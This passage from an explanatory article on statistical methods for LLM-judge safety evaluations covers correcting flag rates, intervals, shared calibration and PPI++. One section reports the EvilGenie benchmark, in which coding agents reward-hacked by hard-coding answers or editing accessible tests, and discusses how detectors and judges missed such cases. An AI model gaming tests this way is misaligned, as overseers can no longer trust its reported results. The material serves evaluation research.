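The labels from each band also need the right weight. Pooling all 2,740 labels without weights would turn 32 observed misses into an estimated 114 and give a recall of 0.58. This estimate is wrong because it treats the upper band, which people read completely, as typical of the other outputs.

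### Partial labels in EvilGenie

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) face this problem in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark for reward hacking. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. They used three automatic methods to detect cheating: extra tests hidden from the agents, a check for changes to the test files, and prompted judges. People then reviewed 27 problems, covering everything these methods had flagged and some solutions that one judge had called heuristic. The team spot-checked some of the other solutions and assumed the rest were legitimate.

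The review gives good evidence about false alarms, but the measured rate of cheating is only a lower bound, as Gabor and colleagues acknowledge. They consider it unlikely that the judges missed many illegitimate solutions that passed all the tests. But they found agents that hard-coded answers and still failed the visible tests. The hidden tests flag only solutions that pass the visible ones, so finding these cases depended mostly on the judges.

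The missing labels also affect the judges' scores. On 308 solutions by two of the agents, GPT-5 missed 2 of 12 known cases of reward hacking, for a recall of 0.83. (For all seven judges compared, the published flags, false alarms and misses add up to 11 known cases, not 12.) With so few cases, the interval for that recall runs from about 0.5 to 0.95. The true recall is probably lower than 0.83, because a human reviewed everything GPT-5 caught and could add it to the known cases, but a case it missed could be added only if another method flagged it. Both known misses were on a problem with a faulty test, which the team considers debatable.

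### Correcting a reported rate

Many safety reports use a judge to measure how often a model gives unsafe answers, and publish the share of outputs it flags without correcting for the judge's errors. The judge in the running example flags 2.6% of outputs, although only 2% are unsafe. Multiplying the flag rate by precision, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, gives 1.6%, which is too low because it leaves out the unsafe outputs that the judge did not flag.

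A correction for both false alarms and misses starts from the two ways an output can get a flag. If b is the unsafe share, then

flag rate = recall × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)

Solving for b gives

b = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

For the judge in the running example, the corrected rate is (0.026 + 0.9898 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.9898 − 1) = 0.0158 / 0.7898, or 2.0%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening.

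The correction can be wrong if the recall or specificity used in it is wrong. Suppose a new model also gives unsafe answers 2% of the time, but in an unfamiliar style, so the judge's recall falls to 0.60. The flag rate is then 2.2%, and the correction with the old recall gives 1.5%, so readers would wrongly conclude that the new model is safer than the old one.

A small change in the false positive rate does more damage. If recall stays at 0.80 but the judge flags 2% of the new model's safe answers instead of 1%, the flag rate is 3.6% and the correction returns 3.2%. More generally, if recall has changed by Δr and the false positive rate by Δf since the judge was tested, the corrected rate is wrong by

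(b × Δr + (1 − b) × Δf) / (recall + specificity − 1)

where the denominator uses the old values. With 2% of outputs unsafe, a given change in the false positive rate matters 49 times as much as the same change in recall.

### Intervals for the corrected rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive an interval for the corrected rate that accounts for sampling error in the flag rate, in the specificity (estimated from safe outputs) and in the recall (estimated from unsafe outputs). If the running judge flags 260 of 10,000 outputs from a new model, and its recall and specificity come from the original 10,000 labelled outputs, the corrected rate is 2.0%, with an interval of 1.5% to 2.5%.

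The team's positive class is "correct", so their sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. If "correct" becomes "safe", their sensitivity is specificity as defined here, and their specificity is recall. In these terms, the judge in their main simulation has a recall of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 10%. They applied it to 1,000 outputs and calibrated it on 200 others with human labels. Such a judge overestimates the unsafe rate when the true rate is below 25% and underestimates it when the true rate is above 25%. Over 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true rates, an interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates near 25%. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

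Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the human labels between the two classes. For the judge in the running example, their approximate rule gives about 8 safe outputs for every unsafe one, and minimising the variance exactly gives about 12. The safe class gets more labels because nearly all outputs are safe, so a small error in specificity has a large effect on the corrected rate. A developer may therefore need more safe labels to estimate the model's unsafe rate, even though measuring the judge's recall requires more unsafe ones.

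The team then tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and the team used 10% of the human choices to correct the resulting win rate estimates for six models. The correction removed most of the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, too wide to separate models with similar win rates.

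Correcting win rates can make a ranking worse. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the corrected rates put all six models in the right order in 37 of 100 random divisions of the data, and the raw rates never did. But with GPT-4.1, which was already accurate, the raw rates gave the right order in 86 divisions and the corrected rates in only 46, because the small calibration sample added more error than the correction removed. With 40% of the human choices used for calibration, the corrected rates gave the right order in 75 divisions and the raw rates in 61.

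The correction needs human labels, so a developer could instead ignore the judge and count the unsafe outputs in the labelled sample. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to give a lower variance than this count. For the judge in the running example, if people label a random sample, the corrected rate has about 7% more variance than a simple count of the same labels, even with an unlimited number of flags. The correction is more useful when the developer can reuse old labels for many new logs, which requires the judge's error rates to stay the same.

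### When models share calibration data

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when they don't. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered exam questions from MMLU-Pro. Two prompted judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. In the shared version, he measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers only and used them to correct the results for both models, as a company might do when a new model arrives.

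He also treats "correct" as the positive class. The table restates his biology results for Mistral Large as shares of wrong answers, with a wrong answer standing in for an unsafe output. The last column gives the estimated difference in percentage points, with its 95% interval.

| Method | Gemma 3 wrong | Qwen 2.5 wrong | Gemma minus Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 23.4% | 28.2% | −4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | 30.1% | 17.4% | +12.7 (7.9 to 17.3) |
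| Correction with Qwen's error rates for both | 75.6% | 42.3% | +33.0 (19.4 to 49.3) |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | 42.5% | 42.3% | +0.2 (−52.8 to 63.5) |
| PPI++ | 19.3% | 34.2% | −14.9 (−23.7 to −5.9) |

Gemma made fewer mistakes, but the raw verdicts indicated the opposite, and the shared correction made the error much larger. The corrected estimate's interval excludes zero by a wide margin, so a reader would have no reason to suspect the error. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the shared correction gave a difference of +21.8 points, which also has the wrong sign.

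The main cause was a difference in false positive rates. Mistral Large rejected 1.2% of Qwen's correct answers and 25.4% of Gemma's, while it caught 39.5% of Qwen's wrong answers and 34.8% of Gemma's. With these figures, the error formula above gives an overestimate of about 46 points for Gemma's share of wrong answers, most of the 52 points in the table. The denominator was only 0.38, which more than doubled the effect of the mismatch. For the running judge it is 0.79, so the same mismatch would produce about half as much error.

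Sharing error rates can't explain every poor estimate, because Qwen's own error rates also gave a poor estimate for Qwen. The interval for its proportion of wrong answers was 30.0% to 61.9%, which excludes the true 28.2%. All the results for a subject come from a single split of its questions, so an unlucky split may have contributed.

Fiedler recommends measuring recall + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, separately for each model, and reporting the difference with an interval. In biology this check would have shown clearly that sharing a correction was unsafe, because the interval was far from zero with both judges. In mathematics the interval included zero, yet the shared correction produced a difference of 9 points with one judge and 6 with the other, although the models were almost equally accurate. Passing the check therefore doesn't show that sharing a correction is safe.

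PPI++, the last method in the table, needs labels for each model, but in this comparison it used no more labels in total than the shared correction. It starts from the share of positives that people found in a labelled sample, then adjusts for whether the judge flagged more or fewer outputs in that sample than in the whole log:

estimate = share in sample + λ × (flag rate in log − flag rate in sample)

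The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's flags follow the labels. With a poor judge, λ is near zero and the human count stays almost unchanged, whereas the other correction divides by a number near zero. PPI++ was the most reliable method in Fiedler's tests, although in biology it overestimated Gemma's lead and its interval narrowly excluded the true difference.

It also suits the running judge, for which the best weight is about 0.61. Suppose people label a random 500 outputs from a new model and find 12 unsafe (2.4%), while the judge flags 15 of the 500 (3.0%) and 2.6% of the whole log. The estimate is 2.4% + 0.61 × (2.6% − 3.0%), or about 2.2%. Its margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the human count alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take nearly twice as many labels. The 500 outputs must be a random sample of the log being measured.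 Lee and colleagues show that this kind of estimate becomes biased if the labelled sample has a different base rate from the log, for example because the developer added unsafe outputs from an old collection.
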